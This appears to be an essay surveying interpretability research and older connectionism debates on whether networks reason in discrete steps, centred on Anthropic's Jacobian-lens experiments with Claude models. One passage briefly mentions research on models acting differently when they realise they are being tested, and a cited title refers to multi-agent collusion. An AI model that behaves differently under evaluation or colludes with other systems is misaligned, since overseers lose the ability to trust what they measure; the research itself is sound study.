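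The usual reply is to restrict the conversion. A linear conversion, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, can do little of the computation itself. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear conversions came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. A restricted test can therefore distinguish a network that has learned something from one that hasn't. But it doesn't establish which of several algorithms the network uses. In the three-neuron example, both algorithms fit without any conversion.

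One drawback of the restriction is that it assumes networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is not stored this way, including Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that models represent numbers on a helix. A researcher who allows only linear conversions may therefore miss steps that use such information. But once nonlinear conversions are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how complex they may be.

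Sutter and colleagues also concede that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting. It guarantees that a suitable conversion exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This point answers the theorem well but the experiments less well, because there the conversions did work on sentences the researchers had held back. A more useful safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network and see how much better the trained one does. The control tasks for probes follow the same logic.

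### What single neurons do

Both objections would matter less if networks had natural units that researchers didn't have to construct. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but for years most researchers thought they were too muddled. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 an Anthropic study of a small language model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and researchers at OpenAI could make sense of only about 1.7% of the neurons they examined.

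Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had started the OpenAI project, looked at each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, about 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be a single job that had grown in stages. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both.

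Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, studied what a neuron contributes to the output. Earlier work had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

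This standard is more lenient than Cammarata's, since it counts "adds the word John" as one contribution even though the two Johns are unrelated. But it may be more useful for tracing steps, because later layers receive only what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still read how the fact is stored even though it is spread across many neurons.

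Superposition may still exist despite these results. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the running activation that passes from layer to layer, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, features may overlap little in the neurons that do the computing, but heavily in the activation that connects them.

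### A quarter of a million parts per word

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs at a time. The model they used sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. The researchers also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some had several unrelated ones.

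In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its error may rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

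Nobody could follow an explanation with 286,000 entries for each token, even if every entry had a clear label. These counts cover everything the model needs to predict ordinary text, but a particular answer may depend on far fewer neurons. As inneratom-ai notes, earlier work by the research organisation Transluce found that neuron circuits can be small and faithful. To explain a large model completely, though, researchers would have to group neurons into bigger units and describe what each unit does as a whole. That is possible only if the units interact weakly enough to meet Simon's condition, and labels for single neurons can't show whether they do.

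In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that much research on explaining AI divides a system into pieces and explains these one at a time, which leaves it unclear how the trained system works as a whole. Someone who knew that Haiku has one part for "near 92" and another for "ends in 5" still couldn't explain the answer 95 without knowing how the two combine. Kästner and Crook recommend that AI researchers keep looking for mechanisms but use several methods together, as biologists do, to find out how the parts are organised as well as what each one does. Simon also allowed that someone who believes the parts explain the whole in principle may have to be "a pragmatic holist", because working out the whole from the parts is so difficult.

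### Two laboratories change course

The researchers with the most experience searching for these steps have become less ambitious. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand how models work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text are progressing faster.

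Part of the difficulty is that, in published measurements, substitute models and isolated circuits both leave out some of what the original model does, and the number of active neurons grows with model size. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. Lindsey also gives reasons for looking inside models that don't depend on whether the steps exist. The team has to investigate why models have misbehaved, and it expects the models' written reasoning to become a less reliable guide.

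*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. A talk about that decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes research on how models behave when they realise that someone is testing them. The researchers succeeded by taking the difference between the model's activations on two prompts and subtracting it, whereas trying to understand the model almost completely did not help. A researcher can change a model's behaviour in this way without knowing any of the steps that lead to it.

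## The view that there are no steps to find

The third view is a form of holism because it holds that a conclusion depends on the network's whole state at once. Its best-known defences date from around 1990, when psychologists and philosophers were arguing about connectionism, the idea that the mind works like a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The dispute was mostly about human thought, and the networks were tiny by today's standards, but both sides wanted to know whether people can put into words any of what happens between a network's input and its output.

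### Rules that are only roughly true

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguishes following rules from using intuition. A beginner works through other people's stated rules one at a time. A native speaker or an experienced physicist relies on intuition, which Smolensky attributes to a network. The network represents a concept such as "coffee" as a pattern of activity across many units, but the exact laws apply to the individual units, which don't stand for anything with an ordinary name. A description in terms of concepts and rules will therefore be incomplete, informal or slightly wrong. Smolensky compares such a description to Newton's physics, which works well for everyday objects although quantum mechanics is more accurate.

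The rules are only approximate because each connection is a soft constraint that pushes towards a conclusion without settling it. Suppose a fever adds 2 to the case for flu, a recent vaccination subtracts 3, and a sick colleague adds 2. The network concludes "flu" if the total is above zero. With the fever alone, the total is 2, so the answer is flu. The vaccination lowers it to −1, and the sick colleague raises it to 1. No rule of the form "if there is a fever, conclude flu" describes this correctly, because whether a fever leads to that conclusion depends on the other evidence. Someone could report the sum of three influences, but a report covering thousands, each affecting many conclusions at once, would be as long as the computation.

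Rules can still emerge from such a network. Smolensky describes a model, built with a colleague, Riley, that answers questions about an electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistor increases. Some units represent whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others represent small combinations that physics allows, such as "current the same, resistance up, voltage up". The network represents Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) through many such combinations, rather than as a rule.

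The units adjust to one another hundreds of times before the whole network settles. Parts of the network settle on parts of the answer earlier, in essentially the same order that a program applying the laws one by one would reach them. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always reaches the right answer. Given contradictory information, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, even if that means violating Ohm's law.

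This network does take something like steps, but each step consists of many small adjustments, and the steps match the laws of physics only when the problem is well-behaved. The designers put its knowledge in by hand, so it shows that a network can work this way but not that training tends to produce such networks.

In another model the steps are harder to find. Researchers asked people to describe rooms using 40 features and set a network's connections from the statistics of their answers. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network inferred a coffee cup and no fireplace. A person would explain this by saying that a room with an oven is a kitchen, and kitchens have coffee cups. But no unit stands for a type of room. The network just tends to settle towards combinations of features that fit together well. Smolensky thinks talk of room types helps people understand the network, but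 says one might call it merely metaphorical.

### A network that knows about dogs, cats and fish

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, go further. They start from how people ordinarily think about beliefs. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and concludes that the butler is lying. People assume that he based this on what he knew about the hotel, the train or both, and that there is a fact about which. They also assume that someone can lose one belief at a time, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

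Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions. Ten were true, such as "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". They encoded each proposition as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so that "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 68 connections. Five biases, one for each hidden and output unit, set how easily those units turn on. Training adjusted the connection strengths and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

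Network B had the same training with one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, which stores each fact in its own place, one could point to the addition. Here the two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. The argument runs as follows:

1. Common sense treats a belief as a separate state with its own content, which can cause one conclusion and play no part in another.
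2. In a network like A, each connection helps to store many propositions and each proposition depends on connections throughout the network, so there are no such separate states.
3. Therefore, if networks like A are the right psychological account of human memory, beliefs as common sense understands them do not exist.

The conclusion depends on human memory working like Network A, which Ramsey and colleagues don't argue that it does. They also recognise that a theory can be wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. But they think that if memory did work this way, beliefs would turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that scientists once used to explain heat, because nothing in the network resembles beliefs closely enough. Any number of differently trained networks could correctly classify "dogs have fur" as true, but in their view these networks would have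 nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe.

### Looking for the missing beliefs

The propositions may be stored separately in the network in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and leave the rest alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they reply that critics need to give some reason to expect one.

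Several people suggested looking at the four hidden units. When the input is "Dogs have fur", these take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which mark a point in four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point. The philosopher Andy Clark, who debated the paper with Stich, appealed to cluster analysis, which groups inputs whose points lie close together. Two networks with different connections may group their inputs in the same way. If they do, the networks that correctly judge that dogs have fur could have something in common after all.

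Ramsey and colleagues answer that such a point can't be a belief, because it exists only while the network is processing that input. People can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A critic might then identify the belief with the network's lasting tendency to produce the point, much as sugar tends to dissolve in water even while it is dry. But the same connections produce all of these tendencies. If Clouseau's memory worked this way, it would make no sense to say that his belief about the hotel was at work and his belief about the train was not.

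In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel present a model as a counterexample to that last point, the claim that representations stored in the same units and connections must all be active together. A defender of the argument can reply that whatever acts separately in their model is not truly distributed. But this makes the second premise true by definition and leaves open whether trained networks are distributed in that sense.

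Another criticism is that a description at one level need not rule out a description at another. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate the common-sense picture of ordinary objects either, yet nobody infers that there are no tables or chairs. Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, likewise treats symbolic and physiological explanations as complementary. Ramsey and colleagues try to avoid this objection by limiting their claim to networks that compete with theories of belief at the same level. Their argument then depends on showing that a given network is such a competitor, which can't be determined from its wiring alone.

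### Beliefs and steps

Even if the argument is right about beliefs, it doesn't show that there are no steps. Activity in the hidden units may be too brief to be a belief, but a step only has to last until later computation has used it. In "17 times 6 is 102, and half of that is 51", the 102 is no longer needed once you have the 51.

Network A's own task illustrates the difference. In the codes that Ramsey and colleagues chose, every property that belongs to dogs and cats has at least four ones among its eight digits, and every property that belongs to fish has at most three. A network could therefore judge all seventeen propositions by settling two questions:

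- Is the animal a fish?
- Does the property's code have at least four ones?

It would answer "true" when exactly one of these is the case. Both are the case for "Fish have legs", so the answer is "false". The same rule gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the sixteen but which Network A also judged correctly.

Network A may well work in some other way. But if it does settle these two questions, then "this is the kind of property dogs and cats have" is a step, even though no part of the network stores any single proposition. Asking which of the sixteen propositions it used would still make no sense, because it would have replaced them with a rule.

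### Experts who act without working things out

Another argument for holism comes from human skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the brothers Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and Stuart Dreyfus, an engineer, describe how people get better at skills such as driving and chess. A novice driver changes gear at a fixed speed because the instructor said so. With practice, the driver also goes by the sound of the engine, which is hard to put into a rule, and later uses a plan to decide what to pay attention to. An expert recognises the whole situation as similar to earlier ones and knows what to do without working it out. When experts have to give their reasons, they tend to fall back on rules they learned as beginners, which fits wider evidence that people often misdescribe how they reached a judgement.

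The brothers supported this with a small test. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. The adding should have left him almost no capacity for deliberate analysis, yet he more than held his own.

Simon agreed that experts rely on recognition, but thought that recognition has parts. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* he describes intuition as nothing more than recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), he estimates that a chess grandmaster has stored about 50,000 chunks, which are familiar arrangements of a few pieces. An index that tests the board for particular features leads the player to the right chunk and to what they know about it. The index might check for a king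 in the corner and then for pawns in front of it. These checks are a series of steps, though they happen too fast for the player to notice.

The main evidence comes from memory experiments with chess players. A grandmaster who sees a position from a real game for a few seconds can put back nearly all of about 25 pieces, while a weak player manages about six. When the pieces are placed at random, the grandmaster does little better than the weak player. The grandmaster's advantage therefore comes from knowing many common arrangements, few of which appear on a random board, and not simply from having a better memory for boards.

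Kaplan's games show that strong chess doesn't need much deliberate, verbal reasoning. They can't show that his fast, unconscious processing had no steps, since steps can happen without being written down. The memory experiments are better evidence that the processing has parts, but remembering a position is a different task from choosing a move. A king behind three unmoved pawns can be safe or trapped, depending on where the opponent's rooks are. A player might recognise the position chunk by chunk and still have to weigh all the chunks together, as a network does with soft constraints.

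### Why thoughts seem to need parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start from the fact that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and expect to find it in animals too. An animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

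Systematicity is easy to explain if the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts in different arrangements. If each thought were a whole without parts, being able to have one wouldn't imply being able to have the other. Parts also explain some kinds of inference. A machine can infer "Mary went to the store" from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" by copying one part of the sentence, and the same operation works for any two statements joined by "and".

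A network with a unit for each item in each role can still represent two different thoughts in the same way. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would activate six units: John as the one who acts, loving, Mary as the one acted on, Bill as the one who acts, hating, and Sally as the one acted on. The thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would activate the same six. One could add a unit for "John as the one who loves Mary", and so on, but Fodor and Pylyshyn calculate that the network would then need about as many basic features as there are sentences in the language.

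Critics of connectionism accept that a network can have parts that recombine if it imitates an ordinary computer, but they argue that the theory of symbols then explains thought and the network is only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma: connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by building the system of symbols it was supposed to replace.

Smolensky replies that a distributed pattern does have parts, but that they are approximate and vary with context. Pylyshyn himself had suggested finding the pattern for coffee by taking the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without it. The features left include a hot liquid, a burnt smell and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee gives a somewhat different pattern. The patterns for coffee overlap enough for the network to treat them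 alike, though no single pattern appears in every context.

The coffee example doesn't explain how a network keeps track of who loves whom. Smolensky was working on a method for this at the time, which multiplies the pattern for each item by a pattern for its role and adds up the results. Leaving out the verb, let John be (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1). With suitable patterns for the roles, the method amounts to storing the sum of the two people in one pair of units, and the one who loves minus the one who is loved in another:

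John loves the girl: (4, 3) and (−2, 1)

The girl loves John: (4, 3) and (2, −1)

Adding the two pairs and halving the result gives the pair for the person who loves. For the first thought, this is (2, 4) / 2 = (1, 2), which is John. Every unit's value depends on both people, so no single unit stands for John, but anyone who knows the scheme can recover his pair exactly. Later units can do the same calculation, because it is a weighted sum. If they do, the network is using John as a part of the thought, and that part can affect what the network does next even though no unit stands for it.

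The systematicity argument therefore counts against a holism on which thoughts have no parts. It is much weaker evidence about the order in which a thinker uses those parts. A network could represent John, the girl and the relation of loving separately and still process all its information about them at once.

### Weak and strong holism

These arguments support claims of different strength. Weak holism is the view that steps exist but are numerous, partial and overlapping, so any short list leaves something out. Strong holism is the view that no way of dividing the computation into steps is better than any other. In Simon's building, weak holism would mean that the walls between rooms let some heat through, while strong holism would mean that there are no walls and the rooms exist only on a plan.

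The circuit model and the coffee example are cases of weak holism. Smolensky's position is generally no stronger, since he expects a good theory of networks to explain when and why rules are a good approximation. Ramsey and colleagues come closer to strong holism, but only about stored beliefs. The Dreyfus brothers' account of expertise comes closest to strong holism about the process itself, and it rests mainly on what skilled action is like for the person doing it.

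A single successful division would refute strong holism for a given network and task. In Network A, a researcher could look for a pattern in the hidden units that answers the question about the property's code. The researcher would then run the network on "Fish have scales", which it judges true, and copy in only this pattern from a run on "Dogs have legs". The output should change to "false", as it would for "Fish have legs". This division would be better than others if such swaps worked across many pairs, including propositions not used in the search, and equally simple patterns chosen at random did much worse.

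A failed search for steps is weaker evidence for this view than a successful search is against it, because researchers may have looked for the wrong steps. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can fit one network equally well, but that isn't enough to establish strong holism. Strong holism requires that arbitrary divisions of the computation into steps fit as well as carefully chosen ones.

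Weak holism could be wrong in two ways. Arbitrary divisions might fit just as well, in which case strong holism is correct. Or a short list of steps might predict almost everything the network does, even when the problem is contradictory or time runs out. Those are the conditions under which the circuit model departs from Ohm's law, so tests on easy, well-posed problems would make a network look more orderly than it is. Between these extremes, weak holism is a matter of degree, which researchers can measure by how often a short list of steps gives the wrong prediction.

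## What experiments find inside ordinary language models

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a person would think of a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. If a language model takes the same two steps, replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the network should change its answer from 8 to 6. Researchers at Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the answer changed to 6.

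The experiment is one of many in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. The title refers to a theory that a thought becomes conscious when the human brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude has a small set of concepts that it can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of processing that it can't report. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

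### The Jacobian lens

To make the swap, the researchers had to know which combination of numbers in an activation stands for "spider". They looked for what *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) defines as verbalizable information, which a model doesn't output but could if asked. They did this by working out which words the model would become more likely to produce, now or later in the text, if an activation changed very slightly.

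For each layer ℓ they calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the activation at the end of the network, where t′ is the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much a tiny change in each number in the earlier activation would change each number in the final one. The average covers pairs of positions t and t′ in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.

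To read an activation h, they then calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Multiplying h by J(ℓ) estimates what the activation contributes at the end of the network. The norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the resulting token scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens serve as a description of the activation.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the unembedding matrix uses the first as the score for "ant" and the second as the score for "spider". Suppose also that the later layers swap the two numbers. A middle-layer activation of (3, 0) then becomes (0, 3), and the model outputs "spider". The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to (3, 0), so it gives "ant". The Jacobian lens first applies the Jacobian, which in this example swaps the two numbers, so it correctly gives "spider".

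Averaging over many passages helps separate what an activation generally means from its effect in a particular passage. Strengthening "spider" in a sentence about legs also makes "eight" more likely, but this doesn't happen in most other sentences, so the average mainly reflects the link between the concept and its own name.

Another lens, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. It does this better than the Jacobian lens but tends to skip the intermediate results. On a question whose answer is "red" because the planet is Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Barez and colleagues note that the Jacobian lens's readings in Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones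 show little except the next word.

The lens also gives each token a direction in the activation. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a small push along this direction raises the token's score more, on average, than an equal push in any other direction. Researchers can therefore use the same directions to read a concept and to insert it.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of these directions could reproduce any activation. Because only about 25 of them are usually active at a time, Gurnee and colleagues approximate each activation with a sum of at most about 25 directions. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that such sums can capture. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

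### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose an activation contains 5 units of the spider direction and 1 unit of the ant direction. The swap exchanges these amounts and leaves everything else as it was:

h′ = h + (1 − 5) × v(spider) + (5 − 1) × v(ant)

where v stands for a token's direction. Gurnee and colleagues made such swaps on 50 questions that each required one unstated intermediate concept. They counted a swap as successful if the model's top answer became the one that fitted the new concept. This happened on 54% of the questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

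In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This helps rule out another explanation, that the spider direction might already contain a little of "8", so that swapping it brings in the new answer directly. In that case, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The gap suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

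The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Only about 10–15% of this representation's variation lay in the J-space. Swapping that part redirected the answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part fixed, so that the swap couldn't influence it, the answer was redirected on 6%.

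A concept in the J-space can also serve several purposes. After the researchers swapped France for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for those of France. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and small numbers, and 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, including 42 of 48 for countries but none of the 48 for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes to 101. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly visible. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens.

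Some intermediate results concern words the model hasn't reached yet. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. The model had settled on the last word of the line before choosing the one before it.

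These results are strong evidence that some ways of dividing the computation are better than others, at least for questions like these. A two-step description predicted the effect of most swaps in the larger models. It still failed on 30% of the questions, and it is unclear how many of those failures come from the model and how many from the lens.

### 21, then 42, then 49

Opus 4.5 can calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49 without writing anything down. A person would get 21, then 42, then 49. In the model, all three numbers start rising in the lens's ranking together, but they reach the top in that same order: 21 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers.

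Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order without the lens. They averaged activations over calculations in which the first result was 21, did the same for other values, and added the difference to the activation at one layer at a time. This changed the answer only at around 71% of the way through the layers. Changing the second result worked at around 79%, and changing the final result worked only near the end.

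They then used the lens to swap numbers in Sonnet 4.5:

| Swap | Calculation this implies | Answer that became much more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 21 replaced by 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 replaced by 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" replaced by "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |
| 4 or 17 replaced by another number | a different first sum | almost no effect |

The number 63 led to a different answer depending on which result it replaced, so the later layers were calculating with it, not just passing it on as the answer.

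The steps differ slightly from the ones a person would write. The model seems to combine "times" and "2" into a single operation, doubling, and the 2 never appears separately in the lens's output. The first addition is also missing. The 21 appears already worked out, and changing the 4 or the 17 in the J-space makes almost no difference, so the model apparently does that sum outside the J-space. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, and this hidden sum might involve something similar. A colleague could truthfully report "21, 42, 49", but would need a different tool to find out how the model got 21.

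### What the model does without the J-space

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a recognisable language that the text didn't name. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

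"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, although only some of them depended on it. Similarly, probes could read the total in an image model that didn't use it.

A second test used text with lines of a fixed width. To break each line in the right place, the model has to keep track of how many characters it has used. While the model continued one such text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, it answered "46", and numbers did appear in the lens. The same swap changed this answer to "65". When the model was asked which letter the number starts with, the swap changed its answer from "F" for "forty-six" to "S" for a number in the sixties. The same pattern held across eleven passages.

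The model can therefore hold the same information in more than one form. It can use a character count to break a line without making the count available for other purposes, but a question can bring the count into the J-space. Someone who changed the count there and saw no effect on the line breaks might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't count characters.

A concept can also matter at one stage and not at another. In one experiment, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space barely affected the model's ability to name the country. But when the task was to name a different country, the model failed about five times as often, because it needed the early representation of France to avoid saying "France".

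### Which abilities suffer when the J-space is removed

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, over narrower and wider ranges of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was about to output, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning more than its output. Over the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero, while most predictions in ordinary text stayed the same.

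They then tested fourteen tasks on Sonnet 4.5. Even the heaviest ablation had almost no effect on:

- multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- finding the odd one out in a list
- finding the answer to a question within a passage
- judging whether a text is positive or negative
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Performance fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, translating, answering trivia questions, reasoning in two steps and writing sonnets.

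The researchers interpret this as a difference between automatic and flexible processing. But the tasks on which performance held up also have answers that come from a short list or from the text itself. Most of the tasks on which it dropped require the model to produce its own words. Trivia questions and multiple-choice questions can test the same facts, yet only the trivia scores fell sharply. Part of the damage may therefore be to finding and producing an answer rather than to reasoning. This explanation fits the Spanish experiment less well, because naming an author and continuing a passage both require new words.

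The model did grade-school maths problems both with and without written working, which allows a more direct comparison. Ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps. To get from 21 to 42 without writing anything down, a model has to keep 21 in its activations, where ablation can remove it. Once it has written "21", it can reread the number in the text. This fits the view that written text serves as working memory, though it also shows that the J-space can serve the same purpose for short calculations.

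The J-space seems to have limited room. As the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared in the J-space after the model had read the first few, including animals that came later in the list. The model seemed to represent the category through its members. This is one reason 25 active directions don't amount to 25 separate thoughts.

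Calculation uses more of this capacity than holding a concept in mind. When the model was asked to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, it often represented both at the same word, but when it was asked to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, it usually represented them at different words. At words where one was represented, the other was also represented 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control in which the two tasks came from separate prompts. The answer to the calculation came near the top of the lens's list in 72% of the trials with both tasks, down from 95% when the model only had to calculate.

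### What the lens may miss, and what outsiders found

Like the other lenses, the Jacobian lens returns single tokens, so for "photosynthesis" it shows only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this by averaging activations from passages in which a given word was about to appear. They used the resulting directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of Swan Lake, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". But this version sometimes skips ahead to the answer, and it needs a list of words in advance.

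A list of concepts also leaves out how they relate. The lens can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that eight is the number of legs. Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument makes this a serious gap, because "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" would produce the same list. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, so calling a task "automatic" often describes the result of the experiment without explaining it.

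Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and their essays are collected in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. But they point out that a stimulus enters the human brain's workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and the draft they read didn't show this for Claude.

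Anthropic then added an experiment that blended the input representations of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the blend. In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the network's depth, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. From that point on, "the country is France" describes the network better than "the country is 60% France", as one would hope if the network contains steps that people can state.

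In the second essay, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some concepts in the model are available for both report and reasoning. They are less sure that these concepts form one connected system. The model might use some of them for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through largely unrelated mechanisms. The lens picks out directions that strongly affect later output, so it could find both sets of concepts even if they were otherwise unconnected. They regard the multi-step arithmetic as evidence of a connection, because later results depend on earlier ones.

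Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third essay and ran an independent replication. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, and considers the Jacobian lens a useful approximation to it. With two junior researchers, Nanda built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese open model, from only 25 passages. They reproduced the core findings, including those on intermediate concepts in translation, though some effects were weaker. They could not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, and Nanda thinks the cause may be mistakes in the experiment or the weaker model.

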